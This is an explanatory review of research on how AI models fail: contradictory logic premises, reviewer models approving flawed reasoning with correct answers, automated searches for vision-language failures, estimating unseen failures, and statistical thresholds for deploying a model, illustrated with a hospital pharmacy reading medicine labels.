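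Here is an item of the third kind. The real ones used meaningless random labels, because alphabetical order could give the chain away.

> If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F.
> If P then Q.
> A is true.
> C is false.
> Is F true?

P and Q appear nowhere else, so the solver can ignore that rule. A is true, which makes B true, and B makes C true. But the last premise is that C is false. A solver who overlooks this conflict continues from C to D, E and F and answers "True". A solver who notices it cannot tell which premise is mistaken. F is true if the mistake is "C is false", but nothing follows about F if the mistake is "A is true". Islam and colleagues therefore count "Indeterminate" as correct.

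A logician could object, because in classical logic contradictory premises prove every statement. C is true, so "C or F" is true. C is also false, so F must be true. The same steps prove that F is false. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and describe answering "Indeterminate" when premises conflict as their own convention. The prompt did not state that convention, so some models may have detected the contradiction and still answered "True". The convention makes sense for a refund policy, since a company would want to know that two of its rules conflict.

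Chain length had little effect on accuracy. All seven models trained to give short, direct answers made no errors on chains of 128 links, and the worst of the nine reasoning models still got 70% right. Irrelevant rules had a slightly larger effect. Most models did well with 32 of them, and the lowest accuracy was 65%, from DeepSeek-R1 14B with 64 irrelevant rules.

On contradictions, by contrast, six of the seven direct-answer models never gave the correct answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. The reasoning models answered correctly between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. Several did better with the contradiction at the end of the prompt, but others did better with it at the beginning, so reordering the rules isn't a dependable fix.

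The test design makes the good results on long chains hard to trust. In the first two sets of tests the correct answer was always "True", and in the third it was always "Indeterminate". Gemma 3 27B scored 100% with 128 links, 100% with 128 irrelevant rules and 0% on contradictions. A program that always printed "True" would have got the same scores. A tendency to answer "Indeterminate" could also distort the results, and may explain why the reasoning model that did worst on long chains was one of the two best on contradictions.

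To test whether a model is reasoning or answering from habit, a tester could remove one link from half of the chains. The correct answer for those chains would be "Indeterminate" even though they contain no contradictions, and a model would have to follow the chain to tell the two halves apart. A company with a long refund policy could similarly add or remove one exception and check that the assistant's decision changes.

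The failure on contradictions is more believable, because o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to miss the impossible premises in Golsefid's maths problems. Islam and colleagues didn't test any leading closed models, so we don't know whether the best models of 2026 would detect that A and C can't both be as stated. But if the rules are already in "if A then B" form, an ordinary program can find every contradiction before a model reads them.

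### Judging an argument when its answer is right

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about having a second model review the first one's reasoning, as advocates of checking often propose. The researchers took solutions to maths problems, from grade-school to competition level, and introduced flaws into the reasoning while leaving the correct final answer in place. In some cases they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on a number that was not given. In others they deleted a necessary step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the whole argument with a circular one. They then asked nine models to grade 1,001 of these solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless solutions.

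Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But when solutions reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning, o1 detected only 25.2% of them and GPT-5 only 51.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected about 79%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%.

The models were good at spotting circular arguments and worst at noticing a missing step. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The spoiled solution goes straight from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the answer of 25, without mentioning the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks, treating the subtraction as something the pupil had done mentally.

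Many teachers would do the same. Sun and colleagues had told the models to mark down such gaps, so the grade was wrong by their rules, but this error is much less serious than approving an argument that proves nothing. Another of their examples is debatable. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a pompous solution about toy cars and trucks that cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". Sun and colleagues object that Astra credited the pupil with an equation the pupil hadn't written. The solution did state the same relationship in words, though it asserted the answer without deriving it.

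People did better than most of the models. Each of 195 adults in the United States solved some problems and graded solutions to others. They solved 80.8% of their problems correctly and gave the right grade to 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had correct answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the adults saw only grade-school problems and the models' scores include harder ones. People's grades were also close to chance when a solution was missing a step. The models differ from people in how much worse they are at grading than at solving. The gap was about 6 percentage points for people and more than 40 for GPT-5.

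Sun and colleagues favour the explanation that models often work out the answer themselves and, if it matches the one given, check the reasoning less strictly. They tested this on four open-weight models by taking flawed solutions that the models had accepted and adding 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the solutions. Rejecting them was correct, since the answers were now wrong, but the change shows how much the earlier approval had depended on the answer.

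Models trained specifically to grade reasoning step by step still missed many flawed solutions. When Sun and colleagues tested three such models and one general grading model, the models caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. One possible reason is that developers often label a step as good if a strong model can continue from it to the right answer. Strong models can recover from a bad step, so some bad steps get labeled as good.

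Suppose the refund company asks a model as good as Claude Fable 5 to review 1,000 explanations that all reach the right decision, 100 of them by faulty reasoning. The model would catch about 83 of the 100. It would also wrongly flag 31 to 86 of the other 900 if it erred as often as the nine models, which marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of sound solutions. Somebody would have to read more than 100 flagged explanations, and up to about half of the flags would be wrong. The effort may still be worthwhile, because faulty reasoning that reaches the right decision for one customer may reach the wrong one for the next.

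Wrong answers are much easier for a model to catch. The nine models detected at least 97.4% of them. When a follow-up made the wrong solutions copy the style of the correct ones, most models still caught well over 90%, though Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 88.8%. But the models could solve these problems themselves. If a reviewer checks solutions against its own answers, it will be least useful on the problems it gets wrong, which is where a company most needs a second opinion.

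### Which failures have gone

The leading models now rarely get a maths problem wrong because of a harmless change to the wording or an irrelevant sentence. Alterations far stranger than those in *GSM-Symbolic* barely affected GPT-5.4's performance. A company that uses such a model has little reason to keep a limit it wrote for those failures in 2024, provided it finds the same when it tests the model on its own questions.

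Smaller open-weight models still lose accuracy when the text is scrambled or when several problems share one prompt, and they mostly answer as if contradictory rules were consistent. Many organisations choose these models because they can run them on their own computers and keep customers' data private. Fixes to flagship models don't help these organisations, which may still need the older limits.

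Approving bad reasoning because the answer is right is the failure with the best evidence of persisting in leading models, though it is becoming less common. o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of flawed solutions, while Claude Fable 5 gave them to 16.6%. Both are language models trained to reason at length, so the drop is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the whole approach. Marcus could reply that 16.6% is still high for mostly school-level problems, given that the best systems now solve open problems in research mathematics, as Sun and colleagues note. Skill at solving hard problems evidently doesn't guarantee skill at judging easy ones, so a company has to test the assistant and its reviewer separately.

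The evidence that models fail at long procedures done by hand and at contradictory premises comes from older or smaller models, so it is unclear whether the current leading models share these failures. Both are easy to guard against when the task is formal enough for a program, which can carry out the 255 moves or find the contradiction between two rules. The refund policy is harder because it is in ordinary English, with exceptions that refer to other exceptions, and someone has to translate it into formal rules before a program can help. If a model does the translation, it can lose a rule there too.

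## Whether unknown failures can be found before deployment

A company can write a limit only for a failure that someone has found. The refund company restricts long policies because it knows they cause errors. If its assistant also makes errors whenever a customer mentions two purchases in one message, but nobody has tested such messages, the limits won't exclude them. Developers also can't fix a failure they don't know about. In 2026, several research groups published automated methods to search for such failures.

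### What people leave off a list

Most lists of failure modes come from people who think of something that might go wrong and then write tests for it. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is slow, and that people tend to notice the obvious objects in a picture and overlook the details. Few people would have thought to test whether a model misses horizontal lines more often than vertical ones, because people don't have that problem.

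A model may also fail on a combination of conditions that it handles separately, such as fog and a distant barrier. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give about a billion combinations, so even an automated search can test only some of them.

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods mostly grouped failures a system had already produced. Newer methods use each result to decide what to test next. They run thousands of tests, so they need a way to recognise failures without a person checking every answer, and this method of checking can produce false alarms.

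### Training a model to ask harder questions

Jain and colleagues use three vision-language models. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it, the model under test answers them, and a verifier decides whether each question was fair and each answer right. The search covers any question about 1,000 everyday photographs. Only the questioner learns, by reinforcement learning. Apart from two scaling factors, its reward for a question is

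*D* × *V* × (1 − *C*) − (1 − *V*)

Here *V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't, *C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *D* is larger when the question is unlike earlier ones. An invalid question scores −1, a valid question that the model answers correctly scores 0, and a valid question that it answers wrongly scores *D*.

*D* was essential. Without it, the questioner made the model fail on 66.7% of valid questions, but by repeating a few formulas such as "How many...". With *D*, the failure rate fell to 47.6%, but the questions covered 126 skills instead of 108. Judging the search by failure rate alone would therefore have favored the less informative version.

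Other methods, including an untrained questioner, made the same small model fail on 32% to 40% of valid questions. The trained questioners covered 11 skills that no other method did, such as spotting damage, but missed six that other methods covered, including recognising clouds. The search found 78 skills with one question per photograph, 126 with two and 137 with four, so the list was probably still incomplete when the search ended.

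Replacing a questioner of 3 billion parameters with a stronger one of 7 billion raised the measured failure rate of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 29.4% to 39.0%. Finding no failures with a weak questioner would therefore be poor evidence that a model is safe.

To check for false alarms, Jain and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge the questions and answers again. People agreed with 80% of its sampled judgments about validity and 75% of those about correctness. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, but it still allows for many errors. If the sample was typical and every disagreement about correctness was a false alarm, the failure rate would drop from 47.6% to about 23%. The real drop is probably smaller, since some disagreements will be failures that Gemini missed. Still, a person should confirm a failure before it is used to limit deployment.

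The questions also became less natural as training went on. One is about the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Hardly anybody would ask that, so users would not experience the 47.6% rate.

### Searching combinations of named conditions

A company can't tell from a list of failed questions what to forbid. Chaudhary and colleagues instead search for failure modes, which they define as combinations of named conditions under which a model answers wrongly at least 60% of the time. They wrote 30 conditions for driving, such as a cyclist, a red light or fog, and 33 for a household robot in a kitchen, such as a tipped glass or a toddler.

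A simulator draws the road scenes and an image generator draws the kitchens. In each road scene, the model has to choose between making an emergency stop, slowing down and carrying on. Because the program sets what is in the scene, simple rules can supply the correct answer, and any other answer counts as a failure.

Chaudhary and colleagues allowed 1,000 pictures per search, enough to try 200 of roughly a billion combinations at five pictures each. They compared two ways of choosing which combinations to try. Beam search starts with single conditions, keeps the five most promising, adds another condition to each, and repeats. It favours combinations with high failure rates but marks down any that resemble those it has already kept. Beam search can miss a failure that appears only when two conditions, each harmless alone, are combined. The other method uses half its pictures for beam search,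 then fits a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is. It uses these predictions to choose the remaining combinations.

Both search methods worked well for driving. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5% of randomly chosen combinations qualified as failure modes, compared with 24% of those chosen by beam search and 27% of those chosen by the statistical method. Chaudhary and colleagues then retested the ten worst combinations on 20 new pictures each. Every model they tried failed at least 94% of the time, on average, on the ten that the statistical method had found. In one example, Qwen3-VL's answer was that the car should go because the light was green, although a dumpster stood in its lane. A company could easily turn a failure like this into a rule limiting deployment.

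Many of the kitchen failures were not repeatable. Sonnet failed only 2.2% of the time on new pictures of the combinations where it had done worst in beam search. Five pictures per combination are too few to measure a failure rate, and selecting the worst results favors combinations where the model failed by chance. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time under each of 200 combinations. It will fail on at least three of five pictures about 5.8% of the time, so a search would report about 12 combinations as failure modes even though their true failure rate is below the 60% that the definition requires. When Chaudhary and colleagues used ten pictures per combination in a separate comparison, the share of kitchen combinations that beam search flagged fell from 24.7% to zero.

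Some of the remaining errors were problems with the test rather than the model. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 kitchen pictures, and the model had got 21 of them wrong. Ten of these were clear errors. In four others the generator had drawn the scene badly, and in the remaining seven the correct answer was debatable, because it isn't obvious whether a covered socket near a toddler is a shock risk.

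The driving results also show why combinations are worth testing. With a barrier under a cloudy sky, the failure rate was 15.6 percentage points higher than it would be if the two conditions acted independently. But adding a traffic cone to an obstruction cut the failure rate from 39.7% to 5.7%, perhaps because the cone made the hazard more obvious. A limit based on single conditions would be too loose for the barrier under clouds and too strict for the obstruction with a cone.

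Failures found in one model can also help testers find failures in another. Sonnet failed 76% of the time on the ten worst driving combinations that the statistical method found for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 17% on random combinations.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the search still depends on a list that people wrote. Their driving conditions include rain, fog and wet roads, but no flooded roads or scenes after dark. No search of these conditions, however long, could have found a failure like the one that led Waymo to recall its cars.

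### Changing the picture and the wording together

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) looks for failures by altering questions that a model already answers correctly. It compresses the picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each representing a small piece of visual content, and replaces the most common codes with others. It also paraphrases the text and swaps some of the words. These changes are supposed to leave the correct answer the same, as in CheckList's invariance tests.

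Changing the wording or picture in a test can change the correct answer. A paraphrase can turn "two dogs" into "some dogs", and an altered picture can lose a dog. Filters discard the variants most likely to have this problem. A judge model then compares each apparent failure with the original and checks whether the original answer still holds. It receives the tested model's answer only after this check, and then grades it as right or wrong.

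The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, so the model may have been right to change its answer. People who labelled samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of them.

Some failures appear only when both the picture and the wording change. Duan and colleagues test for these with four versions of each question: the original, one with only the picture changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. They count a joint failure only if the model gets the first three right and the last one wrong. This rule excluded 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. The rest amounted to 91 to 197 per 1,000 joint tests, depending on the task and model. The rate was similar or higher for four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old.

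A joint failure can result from two small effects that add up. Suppose a model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one on the original, 3 points above with the altered picture and 4 points above with the altered text. The changes reduce the lead by 2 points and 1 point, so with both, the right answer should still lead by 2. If the model gets it wrong anyway, the changes must interact. Duan and colleagues found such an interaction in 16.5% of the joint failures for which they had scores. In the rest, the two reductions together were enough to explain the error, so a tester with access to the scores could often predict the failure by testing each change separately.

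Like other robustness failures, these are hard to turn into limits on deployment. Duan and colleagues sort the failures into categories afterwards, but their method doesn't start from conditions a company could write down. For this kind of failure, the case for checking is stronger than the case for restriction.

### Returning to where failures are common

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) used a search for weaknesses to improve a vision-language model small enough to run on a phone. A larger model, the teacher, writes up to four questions about a picture, aimed at the small model's known weaknesses. It grades the small model's answers with the picture in view, then updates a catalogue of weaknesses that guides the next round. The pictures come from 52 collections, and the search must select which collection to draw from.

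If it drew equally from all of them, it would waste many questions on pictures the model handles well. If it drew only from those with the most failures, it might never return to a collection that happened to start well. The rule is a compromise. The chance of drawing from collection *s* is proportional to

*ε*/*N* + (1 − *ε*) × *r*

where *N* is the number of collections, *r* is the failure rate so far in collection *s*, and *ε* is the exploration share, set at 0.35. The weights don't add up to 1, so each has to be divided by their sum. With three collections, the calculation looks like this:

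| Failure rate so far | Weight | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.117 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.149 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.117 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.182 | 26% |
| 40% | 0.117 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.377 | 53% |

If the search used failure rates alone, the first collection would get only 9% of the draws, and a collection with no failures so far would get none. In this example, the part of the weights that is the same for every collection makes up about half of the total, so the search explores more than you would expect from the figure of 0.35.

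The researchers started the catalogue with 13 weaknesses they already suspected. In 300 rounds, the teacher added 24 more, including misreading stem-and-leaf plots and answering simple arithmetic questions with gibberish. The small model wholly or partly failed 78.3% of the graded questions. A high failure rate is expected when most questions target known weaknesses.

All 24 new weaknesses had appeared by round 51, and the next 10,872 graded questions added none. Hashmi and colleagues take this to mean that the catalogue fills up within a few dozen rounds. It may also mean that the search had stopped testing for other kinds of weakness. The teacher targeted known weaknesses again and had to sort every failure into one of 19 categories. It also can't catalogue a failure it doesn't detect, as Hashmi and colleagues admit, and any mistake it makes in reading a picture can produce a false alarm.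 One of the 13 original suspicions, about geometry and multi-step maths, received no targeted questions, so the search can't have ruled it out.

Extra training aimed at the catalogued failures raised the small model's score on reading documents from 70.9 to 72.5, while the same amount of randomly chosen training data resulted in 70.3. The researchers also caught a failure that their own training had made worse. On prompts that call for long answers, the model sometimes repeated a phrase until it ran out of space. The rate rose from 1.0% to 4.3% while the average benchmark score improved, so a company that looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the problem. A final stage of training brought the rate down to 0.3%.

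### Estimating what remains unseen

When a search stops finding new failures, there may be few left, or the testers may be looking in the wrong places. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species in a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating kinds of program behaviour as species. Species seen only once are the most informative, because a forest with many of them probably also holds many species that nobody has seen yet.

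The Good–Turing rule turns this into a number:

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use, and eight kinds of failure each appear exactly once. The chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is about 0.8%.

This is because only eight of the 1,000 tests showed a kind of failure that appeared in no other test. A test picked at random from the 1,000 therefore has an 8 in 1,000 chance of showing a kind of failure not seen in the rest, and the next test should have about the same chance of showing a new one. A kind of failure that has already appeared 50 times doesn't affect the estimate, although it may matter far more to users.

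The estimate is rough, because another 1,000 tests might easily show five one-off failures, or eleven. If the estimate is right, a robot that reads 300 gauges a day would run into about two new kinds of failure on its first day. That daily number should fall as the company discovers more kinds of failure.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when testers have found no failures, the rule gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error. To get this bound, testers have to sort correct behaviour into kinds, as well as failures. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. If testers sort only failures and have found none, the rule gives zero, which would be far too reassuring.

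The answer also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures. If "misread a thin needle" and "misread a dial in glare" each appear once, they add two to the count of kinds seen only once. If the tester records both as "misread a dial", that kind has been seen twice and adds nothing to the count. A company could therefore make its product look better understood by using broader categories.

The rule assumes that the next test comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and that earlier results don't influence which tests come later. Targeted search breaks both assumptions. It asks more questions than customers would in areas where failures are common. It also returns to failures it has already found, so a kind of failure that appeared once soon appears several times and no longer counts as one seen only once, which makes the estimate too low. A search that rewards unusual questions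 could instead make the estimate too high, by turning up one-off failures that no customer would meet.

Böhme found that the ecologists' estimates still worked fairly well for AFL, a testing program that uses earlier results to choose its next inputs, and that their bias shrank as the tests went on. This is encouraging for a tester deciding whether to keep a search running, because the estimates concern what that search will find next, but a company can't use them to predict what its customers will find.

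*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. In both targeted search and random testing, several systems most often got the direction of a baby seat wrong. The next most common failure was missing a suitcase in the targeted search, but making the opposite mistake about the seat's direction in random testing. A company that set its priorities from the targeted search might have worked on the suitcase failure before this second baby seat failure.

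### What a search adds to a limit

A search is most useful when it finds a condition that people can name, that nobody had thought to test, and that still causes failures on fresh inputs. The dumpster at the green light meets this standard, but many of the kitchen failures don't. A company can immediately exclude such a condition from deployment and send the examples to the developer. Each new version of the system needs a new search as well as the old tests.

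A search can't prove that no failures remain. It may find nothing because the model is good, the questioner is weak, the grader misses errors or the list leaves out floods. To estimate the failure rate in use, a company still needs a separate random sample of real use. It can also apply the Good–Turing rule to that sample. Even then, an estimate of 0.8% doesn't show what the unknown failures are or how much harm they could do.

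A company can avoid some undiscovered failures by allowing a system to be used only in conditions that someone has tested. For a gauge-reading robot, the rules might list the tested types of gauge, distances and lighting. The robot then wouldn't be used on untested frosted-glass gauges, even if nobody knew it failed on them. Rules that banned only thin needles and glare would allow that use. But even the stricter rules don't prevent a failure that depends on something they don't mention, such as the colour of the dial.

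## Whether test results can justify permission to deploy

A list of failures isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a system. The decision also depends on how often each failure would come up in use, how much harm it would do, and how well the company can keep the system away from cases it handles badly.

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy wants to use a vision-language model to read the labels on medicines patients bring from home, so staff don't have to type in every name, strength and dose. In tests, the model misreads 0.5% of labels on flat boxes, 2% of labels that curve around a bottle, and 40% of handwritten labels.

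### Weighting failures by use

To get the overall failure rate, the pharmacy multiplies each kind of label's share of use, *s*, by its failure rate, *f*, and adds up the results:

overall failure rate = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + *s*₃*f*₃ + …

| Label | Share of use | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat box | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Curved bottle | 25% | 2% | 0.50% |
| Handwritten | 5% | 40% | 2.00% |
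| All labels | 100% | | 2.85% |

Handwritten labels make up 5% of the labels but cause 70% of the errors. If staff set them aside, the model's error rate on the rest is about 0.9% (0.85% divided by 95%). If one handwritten label in ten slips through, perhaps because it is a printed label with a correction in pen, the rate is about 1.1%. Handwritten labels would then be only one in 190 of those the model reads, but would cause nearly a fifth of its errors. The pharmacy should therefore test how well staff sort the labels as well as how well the model reads them.

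Another hospital could get a very different figure from the same test results. If 10% of its labels were handwritten and the rest were split between boxes and bottles in the same proportion, the model would misread 4.8% of all its labels.

The pharmacy can test 1,000 labels of each kind and weight the results by these shares afterwards. Zhao points out that even tests designed to find faults can count towards an estimate this way, as long as the tester knows how likely each case was to be chosen. But weighting can't make up for missing tests. If nobody tested labels in a foreign language, the sum is missing their failure rate.

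### Counting the harm

In *RxScribe Bench*, a test from the company Zstate AI, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) separate errors by how dangerous they are. Misreading a manufacturer's name is a nuisance, but reading a dose of 50 mg as 500 mg could kill someone. They ran four leading models three times each on 200 handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India and counted how often each model invented something. GPT-5.6 looks safer than Claude Opus 5 by total count, with 1,771 cases to 2,211, but it was slightly worse in the most dangerous category, invented medicines and wrong active ingredients, with 600 cases to 549.

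Most of the errors in that category were wrong active ingredients. A prescription usually gives only the brand name, so the models had to supply the ingredient from memory. A pharmacy could avoid many of these errors by looking up the brand in a database, though the model would still have to read the brand correctly.

The formula can include harm by multiplying each term by a harm score. But it is hard to decide how many misread manufacturer names equal one overdose, and many trivial errors could outweigh a few terrible ones. Zhao's alternative is to grade failures by severity and set a limit on the serious ones. The EU's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy without giving a number, so the pharmacy has to choose the limit itself. For example, it might accept fewer than one dangerous misreading in 1,000 labels.

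### How many tests a claim needs

If the model makes a dangerous error on a proportion *p* of labels, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The pharmacy can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record very unlikely, with 5% as the usual cut-off:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

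A single dangerous error in those 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the test no longer supports the claim. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the pharmacy allows, would have only a 22% chance of labeling all 3,000 without a dangerous error. A longer test would improve its chances. With 12,000 labels, up to six dangerous errors would still support the claim, and the same model would have about a 61% chance of passing.

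The bound is easy to misuse, because a clean record can come from a poor test:

- If the 3,000 photographs show only 100 different labels, they may be worth little more than 100 independent tests. The bound would then be close to 3%.
- If the grader misses 40% of dangerous errors, a clean record only shows that the true rate is below about 1 in 600.
- If a developer tests ten versions that each fail once in 1,000 labels, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes by luck.

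Perfect results on random labels are also weak evidence that the model can read rare ones. If 1 in 200 labels is in a foreign language, 3,000 random labels will include about 15. Even if the model reads all 15 correctly, its failure rate on such labels could be as high as 18%.

When a test does find failures, the pharmacy should still base its decision on the upper bound. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company will deploy its billing assistant only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. The estimate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company shouldn't deploy it yet. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, and a larger test could show this. If the company found 27 serious failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would be just under 2.5%.

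Zhao also warns that a low average failure rate doesn't make a system safe. A model could meet the pharmacy's limit and still make its few dangerous errors on the most dangerous medicines.

### Errors over many steps

A model's failure rate per label can be much lower than its failure rate on a whole job. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, that chance is 95% for 5 steps, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100. To finish 20 steps without an error 99% of the time, a model can average only about one error per 2,000 steps.

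This calculation underestimates the chance of success when someone can correct mistakes along the way. If a check catches nine out of ten errors, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an uncorrected one rises from 37% to 90%. The calculation can overestimate the chance of success if one error makes the next more likely, as when a model misreads the name of a medicine and then looks up the wrong dose.

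Average accuracy can also mislead when failures cluster. Suppose two wards use the same model, which makes no errors on one ward's labels and misreads 2% of the other's. The average accuracy is 99%. At that rate, each ward would have a 37% chance of getting 100 labels in a row right, but the actual chance is 100% in the first ward and 13% in the second.

### Reporting a range

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these calculations in one method. It defines reliability as the chance that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, given how often each kind of task comes up. The method estimates a success rate for each narrow kind of task, combines these rates by weight into a figure for each broad area, and combines those figures in the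 same way for the whole model.

Test results for one kind of task also affect the estimates for other kinds in the same area. If the pharmacy had tested thousands of boxes but few bottles, its results on boxes would influence the estimate for bottles. This helps when the two kinds are similar, but it could be dangerous for handwriting, because a few handwritten tests might not be enough to outweigh the good results on print.

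The method is Bayesian. It starts with a belief held before the test, called a prior, and updates it with the results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. If the prior is worth two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, the estimated chance of heads is 5/14, or 36%. Someone who started from a different prior could get a different estimate from the same tosses.

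Imprecise probability deals with this by using a set of priors and reporting the range of estimates they produce. If the prior can be worth one to three heads and one to three tails, the estimate runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. (The paper gives 31% to 38%, which is too narrow.) With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors all give about 30%. A wide range therefore means that the pharmacy's conclusion still depends on what it assumed, and a cautious pharmacy would go by the worst figure in the range.

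The paper is also the source of GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading tests. The first, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the second, RACE-H, has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Weighting these scores by three different mixes of questions gives the following overall accuracy:

| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
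|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

A company that doesn't know what its users will ask could deploy Sonnet with some confidence that the mix of questions hardly matters, but it would have to find out the mix before deploying GPT-4o. GPT-4o's low score on the exam questions is a little suspicious, however, because the smaller GPT-4o mini got 82% on the same ones. Something about the set-up, such as the way GPT-4o formatted its answers, may have lowered its score.

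Other results in the paper also need checking. Based on the test scores, GPT-4o would get about 68% of the paper's overall mix of coding and reading tasks right, the lowest of the four models. Yet the paper's forecast of future reliability starts at 80% to 87% for all four and ranks GPT-4o second. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the mixes are based on the sizes of public test sets rather than on real use. They also limit the method to tasks that each start in a new session, so it doesn't cover agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

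### From the test to the hospital

All these calculations assume the labels in the test resemble the labels in use. Medical imaging has a well-known example of what can happen when they don't. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87, where 1 means it always ranks an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

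In 80% of the collapsed-lung cases, the X-ray showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the others, probably because it had learned to detect the tube. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a hospital would most need it because their lives are in danger.

A radiologist noticed the problem by looking through the cases the model had missed. A simple program that grouped similar images also detected it, since drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few. The same program found no useful groups in a set of bone X-rays. Labelling every important subgroup in advance is more systematic, but it works only for subgroups that someone thinks of. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model, they found that it detected 98.1% of all fractures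 but only 90% of the subtle ones.

These models are old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the patient groups on which medical systems fail often don't match the information developers have about patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that sorting patients by recorded attributes misses unrecorded causes of failure in the image itself. Similarly, the pharmacy might record the type of each label but not the age of the phone that photographed it.

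A model's accuracy can also depend on how staff access it. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four models could tell which way the letter E was facing on eye-test charts. One model was 25 to 27 percentage points less accurate in its chat interface than when a program sent it the images directly. The study used only seven charts, and nearly all of the difference came from letters facing one direction. Still, if staff will use a chat app, the pharmacy should test the model in that app.

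Real patient records are a better test than exam questions, though an imperfect one. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an open model, gpt-oss-120b, could find medication problems in the coded health records of 277 patients. The model flagged every patient whom the reviewing clinician judged to have a problem, but it got all of the problems and the remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. Errors in applying general knowledge to a particular patient outnumbered factual errors by six to one, so a test of medical knowledge would have missed most of the errors.

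The researchers deliberately picked many difficult patients, so the 46.9% doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary patients. A third of the patients they originally selected had at least one standard warning sign for unsafe prescribing, compared with about 4% of the group they selected from. Estimating the rate for a typical clinic would require reweighting the results. The single reviewer also saw the model's findings while judging each case, which may have made agreement more likely. The study used old records, so no doctor acted on the model's advice.

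Normand and colleagues also describe a trial in which Korom and colleagues built an assistant based on GPT-4o into the record system of 15 clinics in Nairobi. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the assistant's advice caused harm, and no clear improvement in how patients said they felt.

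The Nairobi trial measured clinicians working with the assistant, whereas most tests measure the model alone. A model's error rate alone doesn't show whether it will help or do harm, because clinicians may ignore its bad advice, or stop thinking for themselves even if it is accurate. The pharmacy could test the model's effect in a small trial with its own staff, in which some labels go through the model and others don't.

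### Testing again after an update

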